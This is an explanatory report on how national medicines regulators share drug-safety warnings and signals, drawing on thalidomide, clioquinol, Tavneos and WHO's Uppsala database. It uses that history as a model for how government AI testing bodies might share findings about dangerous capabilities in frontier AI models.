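# Sharing drug-safety signals between national regulators as a model for AI test findings

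## Medicines regulators, AI testers and the question of who is told

Medicines regulators are government bodies that decide whether a company may sell a drug and monitor the drug once people are taking it. When a regulator in one country suspects that a drug is doing harm, regulators elsewhere usually hear about it. They share information through a pooled database in Uppsala, Sweden, agreements to exchange confidential papers, and regular calls. Each country then makes its own decision about the drug. Since 2023, a number of governments have also set up bodies that test artificial intelligence for dangerous abilities, often in models built by companies in other countries. Whether these bodies should share their findings in the same way depends on how the drug system works and why it is needed even though every new drug goes through trials first.

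### What trials miss

Before a new drug goes on sale, researchers test it in a few volunteers, then in a small group of patients, then in a larger group, where they compare it with other treatments. If the results are good enough, the company receives a marketing authorisation, which is legal permission to sell the medicine. The authorities can later restrict, suspend or revoke this permission. These trials are good at showing whether a drug works and what its common effects are, but they are poor at finding rare harms, mostly because they include too few people.

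Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, and the maker tests it on 3,000. Each patient has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding it, so the chance that all of them do is 0.9999 raised to the power of 3,000, or about 0.74. The trials therefore have about a 26% chance of finding even one case. The maker would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing one. Even then, a single case would be weak evidence that the drug was responsible, because people also get liver failure for other reasons.

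Regulators know this and have never relied on trials for the job. Since 1995 those in Europe, Japan and the United States have shared a guideline on drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. It was issued by the ICH, the body in which regulators and drug companies agree technical standards. *Population Exposure* (1995) anticipates that about 1,500 people will receive the drug in total, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year. It does not expect trials to characterise harms that strike fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If none of the 100 patients treated for a year comes to serious harm, the regulator can be fairly confident only that the true yearly rate is no higher than 3%. A harm that struck 2% of long-term users would still have about a 13% chance of not appearing among them.

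Many drugs reach the market with less testing. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public assessment reports for all 498 medicines with a new active substance that the EU approved through its central procedure between 2011 and 2023. The median medicine had been tested in 1,787 people, or 333 if it was for a rare disease. With those numbers, the chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 harm even once drops to about 16%, or 3% for a rare-disease medicine. Even these counts are generous, because they include healthy volunteers and anyone who took a single dose. Of the 101 rare-disease medicines meant for long-term use, Bouwman and colleagues could confirm only one as meeting the guideline's standard for six months of treatment, although the assessment reports gave no six-month figure for 55.

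The number of people in trials has also fallen, from a median of about 1,900 in 2011 to generally under 900 from 2017 onwards. These figures cover all medicines, so a growing share of rare-disease drugs could explain part of the fall. Small trials alone did not predict which medicines would later leave the market. Medicines that companies or regulators withdrew, for any reason, had gone through larger trials than those still on sale, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

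Drug trials are limited by their length and choice of patients as well as their size. Most trial patients take the drug for less than a year, so trials miss harms that take longer to appear. Trial doctors also tend to choose people who have one illness and take few other medicines, but once the drug is on sale, doctors prescribe it to people who are old and frail or already taking several other medicines.

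### Reports after sale

Many more people take a drug once it is on sale. If a million people take the drug with the 1-in-10,000 harm, about a hundred of them will suffer it, and some of their doctors will wonder whether the drug was the cause. Regulators therefore collect adverse event reports, each of which records one patient's suspected harm after taking a medicine but does not show that the medicine caused it. FDA's *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs* explains that in the United States manufacturers must submit these reports, while doctors and the public may do so voluntarily. Safety evaluators and epidemiologists then search a database of the reports for patterns. Any response is usually limited to a change to the label or a letter to doctors, but in rare cases the agency reconsiders whether the drug should be on sale.

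The reports have this reach but are less precise than a trial. They lack the fixed number of patients that a trial has and the comparison group that most trials have. Many doctors never report, and nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug, so the regulator cannot simply divide the number of reports by the number of users to get a rate.

The same arithmetic explains why regulators want each other's reports. In a country where 20,000 people take the drug, the 1-in-10,000 harm will produce about two cases, which a busy regulator could easily attribute to chance. Ten such countries together would have about twenty. Regulators in countries where a drug went on sale earlier may also have more evidence of its harms. German doctors had been prescribing the antidepressant nomifensine since 1976, and an estimated ten million people had taken it before it went on sale in the United States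 in July 1985. At the time, American officials knew of fewer than twenty cases in which it had destroyed patients' red blood cells, none of them fatal. Reports from abroad that year showed that the reaction could kill. The manufacturer withdrew the drug worldwide in January 1986.

### Who can take a drug off the market

Five regulators come up often: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency (EMA), Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), Health Canada, and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA can take a drug off their own markets, while the EMA and the PMDA assess drugs and advise the authorities that make the decision.

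A case from 2026 shows the difference in practice. Tavneos (avacopan) treats a group of rare diseases in which small blood vessels become inflamed. The first concern was about the trial data. In FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* (2026), the agency's drug centre alleged that study staff who knew which treatment each patient had received had manipulated the results to make the drug look effective. The trial was small, with 331 patients, and the FDA's concerns centred on how the developer had reclassified the results of nine of them, according to MedPage Today's *FDA vs. Amgen* (2026). The second concern came from reports after the drug went on sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA weighs pulling Amgen drug* (2026) reported that the FDA had linked Tavneos to 76 cases of liver injury, eight of them fatal. The trials had already shown that the drug could damage the liver, but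 the deaths were new, as was a syndrome in which the liver's bile ducts disappear.

The FDA can end an approval on its own authority, but not quickly if the company resists. In January 2026 it asked Amgen to withdraw its drug Tavneos voluntarily, and Amgen declined. In April the FDA's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal and offered a hearing. The drug stays on sale until Amgen removes it or the FDA's Commissioner orders its removal. Amgen (2026) was still disputing the proposal in July, arguing that the evidence for the drug holds up. But under the basic American drug law, U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the health secretary may suspend an approval at once on finding an imminent hazard to public health.

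The EMA has no such power. Its expert committees assess a medicine and make a recommendation, and the European Commission then takes the legally binding decision within 67 days, according to EMA's *Authorisation of medicines*. One of these committees, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), deals only with safety. (Pharmacovigilance means detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines, mostly after they go on sale.) On 25 June, the agency's human medicines committee recommended revoking the authorisation for Tavneos, according to EMA's *Tavneos* (2026). The Commission revoked it on 4 August, as American Pharmaceutical Review's *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings* (2026) reported. The Commission's decision covers the whole EU, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. But most generics and many older drugs never went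 through this central procedure, and each member state's own regulator is responsible for authorisation of those.

Japan divides the work in a similar way. The PMDA reviews the science, an advisory council deliberates, and the health minister grants the marketing authorisation, as Japan Health Policy NOW's *5.1 Overview* describes. The minister also holds the power to cancel it.

*The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* (2012) allow the licensing authority to revoke, vary or suspend a marketing authorisation. The MHRA, an agency of the British health department, exercises that power directly on ministers' behalf. The MHRA (2026) stopped the sale of Tavneos to new patients on 1 September and announced that it intended to revoke the authorisation six months later, to give existing patients time to change treatment.

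In Canada the formal power belongs to the health minister, whose department is Health Canada. One such power, described in the Government of Canada's *Guide to authorities under the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act*, is to order a recall if the minister believes that a product presents a serious or imminent risk of injury. Health Canada took a gentler course with Tavneos. It concluded that the evidence no longer supported the drug's authorisation and had the companies draw up a plan for leaving the market. Existing patients can get the drug under that plan until 22 May 2027, according to Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*.

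### The bodies that test AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them. A pre-release test takes place before the company offers such a model to the public. The company may run the test itself or give an outside body early access. An AI test finding is a test result suggesting that an AI model could cause serious harm. A tester might discover that a model will guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, or that it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help.

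The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, checks the most advanced models for vulnerabilities before their release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens this way. They also point out that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill, which faltered for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House intervened.

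Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") links government testing bodies. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the members' purpose as agreeing on how to measure what advanced AI can do,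 which does not commit them to warn each other about a particular model.

### When the tester and the maker are in different countries

A British tester working on an American company's unreleased model might find that it can do something seriously dangerous. The company would hear of it, since it supplied the model, but it is much less clear whom else the tester must tell. The American government has authority over the company, but people in Japan, Kenya and France would be using the model within weeks of its release, and their governments might want to know beforehand. The tester would also have to consider secrecy, because a full account could contain the company's trade secrets and serve as instructions for causing the harm. There is also little point in sending a warning unless somebody can act on it.

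Medicines regulators have had to answer the same questions about drugs. Governments took on a duty of notification, which means telling other countries about a danger, after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. Regulators can also share a safety signal, which is, roughly, a suspicion strong enough to be worth investigating, well before they have proof. Confidential exchange lets them talk frankly about information that companies own. FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing* gives the American terms. The agency may not show a foreign regulator non-public information until a confidentiality commitment is in place, and the commitment never obliges either side to share anything.

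Finally, each national regulator makes its own decision. A warning from abroad does not bind it, and it weighs the evidence under its own law and at its own pace. Tavneos lost its EU authorisation in August 2026, British doctors could no longer start new patients on it from September, and Canada announced its removal in November. In the United States, the FDA had asked for its withdrawal in January, but the drug's owner was still fighting in July to keep it on sale.

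## Thalidomide and the duty to tell other countries

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in late 1957. Its maker, Chemie Grünenthal, promoted it as a "non-toxic" sedative on thin evidence. *The History of Thalidomide* describes limited experiments and then clinical trials, none of them double-blind. Doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness too. Other companies sold it abroad, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that it was available in 46 countries. The brand names differed, so a British doctor who read a German warning about Contergan might not have realised that it applied to Distaval.

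Thalidomide can stop an embryo's arms and legs from forming if the mother takes it between about days 35 and 49 of pregnancy, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a short biography of an American heart specialist who investigated the disaster. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* reports that some 10,000 affected children had been born worldwide by the time companies withdrew the drug in 1961 and 1962. No treaty required a government that learned of the danger to tell any other government. The news spread mainly through the companies that sold the drug, newspapers and medical journals.

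### How the warning travelled

Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had been asking the mothers of malformed babies what they took during pregnancy. On 15 November 1961 he telephoned Grünenthal to say that he suspected its drug thalidomide of causing the malformations. The company resisted for almost two weeks, then withdrew the drug from the West German market on 27 November, the day after a Sunday newspaper reported the suspicion.

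William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had independently formed the same suspicion. He told the Australian staff of Distillers, the British company that sold the drug as Distaval, and their report reached the London office on 21 November. Distillers announced its withdrawal of the drug on 2 December, after the German news had also arrived. McBride also wrote to *The Lancet*, but the journal did not print his letter until 16 December, after both companies had stopped selling the drug.

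Thalidomide stayed on the market in Canada for another three months. The American company Merrell had been selling it there since April 1961. Grünenthal told Merrell about the German withdrawal at the end of November, and in early December Merrell informed the Canadian government and wrote to doctors advising them not to give the drug to pregnant women. The government allowed sales to continue until 2 March 1962. The Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada's *The Canadian Tragedy* blames the authorities for waiting even though they knew the drug was under suspicion. The health minister, J. Waldo Monteith, denied in July 1962 that there had been any delay, according to The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today*. Some pharmacies still had the drug after March, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*.

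No firm count exists of the children harmed by the Canadian delay, but their approximate birth dates can be worked out. A woman who took thalidomide between days 35 and 49 of her pregnancy would usually give birth 33 to 35 weeks later. Tablets taken between the German withdrawal and 2 March 1962 would therefore have affected children born between about mid-July and early November 1962. The three-month delay made up more than a quarter of the drug's time on the Canadian market, but probably accounted for a smaller share of the harm, because Merrell's letter should have reduced the number of pregnant women taking it. The victims' association counts more than a hundred survivors in Canada altogether.

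Japan took longer to withdraw thalidomide. A letter from Grünenthal reached Dainippon, the main Japanese manufacturer, in early December 1961. The company discussed it with the health ministry within days, and they decided to continue sales. Dainippon stopped shipping the drug in May 1962, when Japanese newspapers reported the story, and began to recall it from pharmacies only in September, more than nine months after the German withdrawal. Japan has officially recognised about 300 survivors, of whom about 50 were born in 1963 or later. The mothers of those 50 must have taken the drug in about May 1962 or afterwards, at least five months after the ministry learned of the suspicion. Some of the children born in the second half of 1962 were also exposed after the ministry knew. Companies in Italy, Belgium and Brazil also kept selling thalidomide for months after German and British companies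 had stopped.

Officials in Canada and Japan heard about the German withdrawal within about two weeks, then spent months deciding what to do, or decided to do nothing. An official telegram from the West German government would have saved them a few days at most, so it is odd that people remember thalidomide mainly as a failure of communication.

Earlier warnings could have prevented much more harm. The American company Smith, Kline and French tested thalidomide in 1958 as a possible product but rejected it, partly because two women in its tests had given birth to deformed babies. In 1959 a doctor working at Grünenthal heard of further babies with birth defects. The Conversation, which takes both facts from the history *The Thalidomide Catastrophe*, asks whether anyone passed this information to Merrell before it began selling the drug in Canada. Companies had the most useful evidence two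 or three years before Lenz's telephone call, and regulators had no reliable way to get it from them.

### Why the United States refused

The United States kept thalidomide off its market in the early 1960s independently of Lenz's warning. According to The Conversation's *Remind me again what is thalidomide*, the FDA received Merrell's application on 12 September 1960. That was fourteen months before Lenz contacted Grünenthal. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before.

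Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. Kelsey objected that the application was incomplete. Merrell had not properly shown how the body absorbed and broke down the drug, its studies of long-term use were too short, and many of its clinical reports read more like testimonials than research. When Merrell sent more material, Kelsey found it inadequate too, and the 60 days began again. She refused because the company had not shown that thalidomide was safe, and she did not know then that it caused birth defects.

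Kelsey's review did later draw on foreign evidence, but of a different harm, nerve damage. Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, had written to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* lists their symptoms, including tingling in the feet and then the hands, unsteadiness, and cramps at night. Kelsey came across the letter in February 1961, after turning the application down, and pressed Merrell on nerve damage. By May, still without a warning from any foreign regulator, she was also asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, since something that damaged an adult's nerves might also harm a foetus.

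Her refusal kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but some Americans still took it. Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, which the law then allowed without the FDA's permission. Merrell told the FDA about the German withdrawal at the end of November 1961. Other Americans found out by chance, including the heart specialist Helen Taussig, who learned of the European babies from one of her students in January 1962 and crossed the Atlantic to investigate. The FDA later found 17 affected births in the United States, some of which it traced to tablets the mothers had obtained abroad.

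### What governments agreed to tell each other

In May 1962 the World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) set its policy, asked WHO to study how governments might exchange information about drug safety and how to get news of serious side effects to health authorities promptly. The next year Denmark, Finland, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed a further resolution. WHO's *Clinical and pharmacological evaluation of drugs* (1963) is a draft of that resolution.

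The Assembly's 1963 resolution was more definite. It asked all member states to tell WHO immediately if, because of serious adverse reactions, they banned or restricted a drug already in use, refused to approve a new drug, or approved one only with restrictions. WHO would then pass the information on to all the other members.

In 1963 the World Health Assembly chose to make this request as a recommendation, so no state broke the law by ignoring it. WHO's constitution also allows the Assembly to adopt binding regulations on a few subjects, including standards for the safety of medicines in international trade.

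The request also applied only to decisions by governments. Read literally, the resolution that thalidomide prompted would not have required West Germany to report the drug's withdrawal, because the government had not ordered it. Grünenthal withdrew the drug itself in November 1961, under pressure from state officials and the press.

Countries would need to share the evidence itself if they wanted to hear of a danger before any government had acted. After several more resolutions, ten countries began to do this in 1968, in a pilot project based in Alexandria, Virginia. They were Australia, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Each sent in the adverse event reports its doctors had filed. Italy and Japan, where thalidomide had stayed on sale so long, did not take part at first.

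The pilot became the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring, whose database is now in Uppsala. Governments still prefer requests to obligations in this field. In May 2026 the Assembly adopted another resolution. According to WHO's *What is Pharmacovigilance?*, it calls on member states to strengthen their systems for monitoring medicines and stresses detecting safety signals promptly.

### What companies must report

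The law requires much more of companies. In 1962, the US Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring drug makers to keep records of adverse reactions and report them to the FDA. Under the current regulation, 21 CFR 314.80 (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*), a company that sells an approved drug must report every case that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of hearing about it, whether it occurred in the United States or abroad.

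"Serious" covers death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects, and events that need treatment to prevent one of these. "Unexpected" means that the drug's current label does not list the reaction, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, if the label mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue still counts as unexpected.

The duty to report generally applies even if the company does not believe its drug was responsible, and a report is not an admission that it was. For cases from its own studies after approval, however, the company has to send an urgent report only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the harm. A company that fails to keep records or make reports can lose the drug's approval.

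The American rule does not cover everything that happens abroad. Companies include serious reactions already listed on the label in periodic reports, submitted quarterly for three years and then annually, but these reports exclude cases from foreign sales. The rule therefore does not require a company to tell the FDA about a surge of known side effects in another country. It also does not require a company to report that a foreign government has restricted or banned the drug.

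Thalidomide was still an experimental drug in the United States. For drugs at that stage, a separate American regulation, also published by eCFR, now requires the company running the trials to notify the FDA and every participating doctor of a potential serious risk within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies for reporting. The information can come from any source, including foreign regulators and sales abroad. A rule like this would have obliged Merrell in 1961 to warn all the doctors who were trying out its tablets.

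Article 23 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a company to inform the national regulator at once if the authorities restrict or prohibit its medicine in any country where it is on sale. The company must also pass on any new information that could change the assessment of the drug's benefits and risks. Another article requires companies to report their own withdrawals, including those made outside the EU for safety reasons, and the EMA forwards these reports to every member state. That article would cover a decision like Grünenthal's of 27 November 1961.

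The EU published a new directive, Directive 2026/2649, on 3 December 2026. It repeals the 2001 version, according to InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026). The reform enters into force on 23 December, but most of it will not apply until December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026). Companies must follow the old reporting rule in the meantime. A few parts apply from the start, including measures to strengthen the EMA's cooperation with regulators outside the EU.

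The reform keeps the duty to report foreign bans but changes some of the wording. In the compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in 2026, the duty has moved to Article 90, and a company must report "without undue delay". The text also specifies that the duty covers restrictions on the company itself or on a firm with which it has a contract. Merrell sold thalidomide under an agreement with Grünenthal, so it would have had to report a ban on Grünenthal's product. A company with no connection to the foreign seller might argue that the clause did not apply to it, but it would probably still have to report the ban because the reform keeps the general duty to pass on new information about risks.

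### Who must tell, and who must act

The duty to share drug warnings involves three separate obligations. A government may have to notify other countries, a company may have to report to each regulator, and a regulator that receives a warning may have to act on it. Only the company's obligation is firmly established in law on both sides of the Atlantic.

The 2001 directive requires EU member states to tell WHO "forthwith" when they take action on a medicine that may affect public health outside the EU, and to send a copy to the EMA. For these countries, the Assembly's 1963 request has in effect become law. The United States' confidentiality commitments with foreign regulators include no similar duty.

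A country that receives a warning has no general duty to restrict the drug. The closest is an EU rule, which the reform keeps, that national regulators must evaluate all safety information scientifically and take action on a medicine's authorisation "as necessary". A regulator would break this rule if it left a warning unread, but not if it studied the warning, disagreed and left the drug on sale. The main exception is the EU's procedure for disputed medicines, which can end in a decision that binds every member state.

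There are good reasons to let the country receiving a warning decide whether to act. Early warnings are sometimes wrong, and if every country had to follow the first to act, one mistaken regulator could deprive patients everywhere of a useful drug. A medicine may also be worth its risks in a country where the disease is common and the alternatives are poor. These reasons do little to excuse Canada or Japan in 1962, since thalidomide was a sedative and other sedatives were available. A duty to answer a warning with reasons by a fixed date might have changed the outcome there. Both governments could have kept the drug on the market, but they would have had to defend that choice in public while women were still taking it.

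### Clioquinol

The drug clioquinol tested the new arrangements within a few years. The Swiss company Ciba, later Ciba-Geigy, sold it in many countries as a treatment for diarrhoea and dysentery, best known as Entero-Vioform. From the mid-1950s, doctors in Japan saw patients with stomach trouble whose legs became numb and weak. Some went blind. The doctors named the disease subacute myelo-optic neuropathy, or SMON, and it eventually affected about 10,000 people. For years many researchers thought a virus caused it.

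In August 1970 the neurologist Tadao Tsubaki announced that most of the patients he had studied had taken clioquinol before their nerve symptoms began. The Japanese government suspended sales the next month, and new cases almost disappeared. This was strong evidence against the drug, though sceptics replied that cases had started to fall before the suspension.

The news soon spread abroad, partly through medical journals. In some countries clioquinol became a prescription drug or left the market during the 1970s, while in others people could still buy it over the counter for an upset stomach. Ciba-Geigy did not end its sales worldwide until 1985, fifteen years after Japan acted, and some other manufacturers continued after that.

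Those who kept clioquinol on sale could point out that doctors had found very few cases of SMON outside Japan, where doctors had prescribed the drug in higher doses and for longer than was usual elsewhere. The difference in dose plausibly explains much of the gap, but it is a better argument for strict limits on dose and duration than for open sale. The small number of foreign cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors who had never heard of SMON could easily mistake it for another nerve disease. Olle Hansson, a Swedish neurologist, found cases in his own country once he started looking. Clioquinol also had little proven benefit against ordinary diarrhoea, so even a small risk of blindness was hard to justify.

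More notification between governments would have changed little after 1970, since the regulators who left clioquinol on sale could read about the Japanese ban themselves. Today's European rules would have required Ciba-Geigy to report the ban to each national regulator, but each could lawfully have studied the report and kept the drug on sale. Requiring companies to report individual cases might have achieved more, and much sooner, since doctors in Argentina had described nerve damage in clioquinol patients in 1935.

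## What a safety signal is, and how reports pooled in Uppsala reveal one

The Argentine doctors who described nerve damage in clioquinol patients in 1935 could not easily find out whether doctors in other countries had seen the same thing. Today their reports would go into VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of adverse event reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted 42.4 million reports there at the end of 2025, about 70% of which had arrived in the previous ten years.

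Nobody could read all the reports, and many concern side effects doctors already know about or illnesses unrelated to the drug. A computer therefore first searches for unusual combinations of drug and reaction, and people then judge which ones deserve a warning.

### What counts as a signal

The standard definition of a signal comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which WHO and UNESCO founded in 1949. *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders*, the plan for a review of published signals, quotes it in full. A signal is information from one or more sources that suggests "a new potentially causal association" between a treatment and an event or group of events, or a new aspect of a known association. The event can be harmful or beneficial. The information must be of a kind that would command the attention of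 regulators, doctors or society, and must be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory and, when necessary, remedial actions".

EU law defines a signal in nearly the same words, in *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database*, a chapter of a 2012 regulation. This definition doesn't require a signal to command attention and doesn't mention remedies, so in the EU a suspicion is a signal as soon as it is likely enough to be worth checking.

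The "new aspect" clause matters because many signals concern harms that doctors already know about. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, and doctors have monitored patients' white cell counts for decades. In 2025 the EMA's safety committee, PRAC, still treated new information about that risk as a signal, because it might change the precautions. The EMA updated the product information and had a letter sent to doctors.

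A signal is a claim about a drug, usually based on more than one adverse event report, each of which is a record of one patient. A single well-documented case of a very serious reaction can sometimes be enough. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *What is a signal?* calls a signal "essentially only a hypothesis", which needs data and arguments to support it.

A statistical flag is weaker than a signal. It means only that a drug and a reaction appear together in a database more often than chance would suggest. Confusingly, specialists call such a flag a "signal of disproportionate reporting", although nobody may have looked at the patients' cases yet.

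A signal becomes a confirmed risk if investigators conclude that the medicine causes the harm. They may well conclude that it does not, since another medicine or an illness could be responsible, as EMA's *Signal management* points out. Once a risk is confirmed, the regulator still has to decide what to do. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* lists the main options in the EU, from routine monitoring and further studies to changes in the product information and urgent restrictions. A regulator can also restrict a drug before the risk is confirmed if waiting looks too dangerous.

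### From a doctor to Uppsala and back

Suppose a doctor in Ghana treats a woman whose liver fails three weeks after she starts a new drug. The doctor fills in an adverse event report with the patient's age and sex, the reaction and its outcome, and the dates she took each medicine. The doctor also records which medicines are suspected of causing the reaction and which she was also taking at the time.

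The report goes to Ghana's national pharmacovigilance centre. Every country in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring has one, set up by its health ministry or another national authority. Patients and companies can report too. Staff at the centre review the report and send it to Uppsala, as *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* explains.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) has run the Programme's operations since 1978 under an agreement between WHO and the Swedish government. It is an independent, self-funded foundation with about 200 staff. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* reports that the Programme has more than 170 full and associate members, covering about 99% of the world's population.

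Members should send their reports at least every quarter, and preferably more often, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. The reports must be in a format compatible with E2B, the ICH's standard for electronic case reports. A country that reports only once a quarter could hold the Ghanaian doctor's report for three months before anyone in Uppsala sees it. By comparison, American law gives a company 15 days to report a serious and unexpected case.

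The computer can count cases together only if the reports use the same names, but companies often sell a drug under different brand names in different countries, as they did with thalidomide. VigiBase therefore codes every product against WHODrug, a dictionary that links brand names to ingredients, and every reaction against MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary. According to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, the database also combines an original report and any linked follow-ups into a single case.

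UMC regularly screens the database. If its reviewers find a credible link between the new drug and liver failure, they send a signal to all members through VigiLyze, UMC's software for finding and managing signals. The regulator in Ghana receives it at the same time as those in Canada or Japan. If a single company is responsible for the drug, UMC also sends that company the signal. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Communicating signals*, the public may read about it later in a WHO newsletter or a scientific journal. UMC cannot restrict a drug anywhere, so each regulator decides what to do.

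Members can search VigiBase themselves without waiting for UMC to find a signal. They sometimes tell each other informally about early concerns or about changes they have made to a drug's label. The public can look up only summary totals, on a website called VigiAccess.

### Europe's reports

EU countries use a second database, EudraVigilance, which the EMA runs. According to the EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), it holds 31.3 million reports on about 17.9 million cases. There are more reports than cases because each follow-up counts as a separate report. In 2025, EudraVigilance received 1.77 million reports on marketed medicines, about 86% from companies and the rest from national regulators. Almost two-thirds of the year's reports concerned patients outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

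EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO* says that the agency has sent European reports to Uppsala since 2017. An EU regulation requires it to promptly make available to WHO every report of a suspected reaction that occurred in the EU. This requirement does not cover reports that companies send to EMA about patients elsewhere. The agency forwarded 658,743 reports in 2025, slightly more than it received from within the EEA that year.

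National regulators in the EU can use the EudraVigilance database to monitor medicines. Regulators outside the EU and international organisations have more limited access, which the EMA revised in April 2025 to comply with data protection law. Companies can download reports within the limits of the access policy, and they downloaded about 6.4 million in 2025. Anyone can see totals for each active substance on a public website, which has also listed individual reports since 2017. Reports in EudraVigilance have to omit or mask certain personal details, since a rare illness and an exact birth date could together identify someone.

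### The Information Component

UMC's main statistical measure is the Information Component, or IC. It compares the number of reports that mention both a drug and a reaction with the number to expect if the two had no connection:

IC = log2((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

expected = reports of the drug × reports of the reaction / all reports

The logarithm is base 2, so an IC of 0 means the pair appears as often as expected, 1 means about twice as often, and 2 means about four times as often.

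Suppose VigiBase contains 40 million reports, of which 2,000 mention the new drug and 10,000 mention liver failure. Liver failure then appears in one report in 4,000, so if it were unrelated to the drug, we would expect about 0.5 reports to mention both. If 12 reports mention both, the IC is log2(12.5 / 1), or about 3.6. If only one does, the IC is log2(1.5 / 1), or about 0.6.

Both results are above zero, but a single report could easily be chance. UMC therefore also calculates a lower 95% limit, which the true value has only a 2.5% chance of falling below. The method describes the uncertainty in the true ratio of observed to expected reports with a gamma distribution, a standard probability curve for quantities that cannot be negative. Its shape is "observed + 0.5" and its rate is "expected + 0.5". With 12 reports, the curve's 2.5th percentile is about 6.6, so the lower limit is log2(6.6),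 or 2.7. With one report, the percentile is about 0.11 and the lower limit is −3.2. The computer flags a pair when the lower limit is above zero.

| Reports observed (0.5 expected) | IC | Lower 95% limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −3.2 | No |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.2 | No |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 12 | 3.6 | 2.7 | Yes |

Four reports out of 40 million are enough here, even if each comes from a different country.

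Adding 0.5 to each count prevents very rare combinations from producing dramatic results. If the expected number were 0.01, one report would be a hundred times as many as expected. With 0.5 added to both numbers, the ratio is only about three, and the lower limit stays well below zero.

The threshold is partly a convention. Panajotovikj and Mestres used a different measure, the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the reaction's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports. In the example, this is 0.6% divided by about 0.025%, or about 24. They flagged a pair only if the ratio's lower 95% limit was above 1 and there were at least five reports, so they would not have flagged the pair with four reports.

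Any threshold will let through false alarms, because there are so many pairs to test. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 reaction terms across VigiBase and three national databases, or about 208 million possible combinations. Most never occur, but if even a million did, and 1% of them crossed the threshold by chance, the computer would produce 10,000 false flags. UMC therefore considers other clues when choosing which flags to examine, such as how complete and recent the reports are and how many countries they come from.

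### What the reviewers look for

A reviewer who receives the flag for liver failure starts by reading the 12 reports. The patients must have taken the drug before their livers failed, and the delay should make medical sense. Liver failure an hour after the first tablet would point to another cause. Recovery after stopping the drug, which doctors call a positive dechallenge, helps support a link. If the problem returned when patients took the drug again, the evidence is much stronger, though no doctor would deliberately try this after liver failure.

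The reviewer then looks for other explanations. Some patients may have had viral hepatitis or taken an overdose of paracetamol. The drug might also be a treatment for liver disease, in which case many of the patients taking it would have suffered liver failure anyway. The computer would flag such a drug as readily as one that destroyed healthy livers. Evidence from outside the database can help too, such as animal studies, earlier trials and what doctors know about similar drugs.

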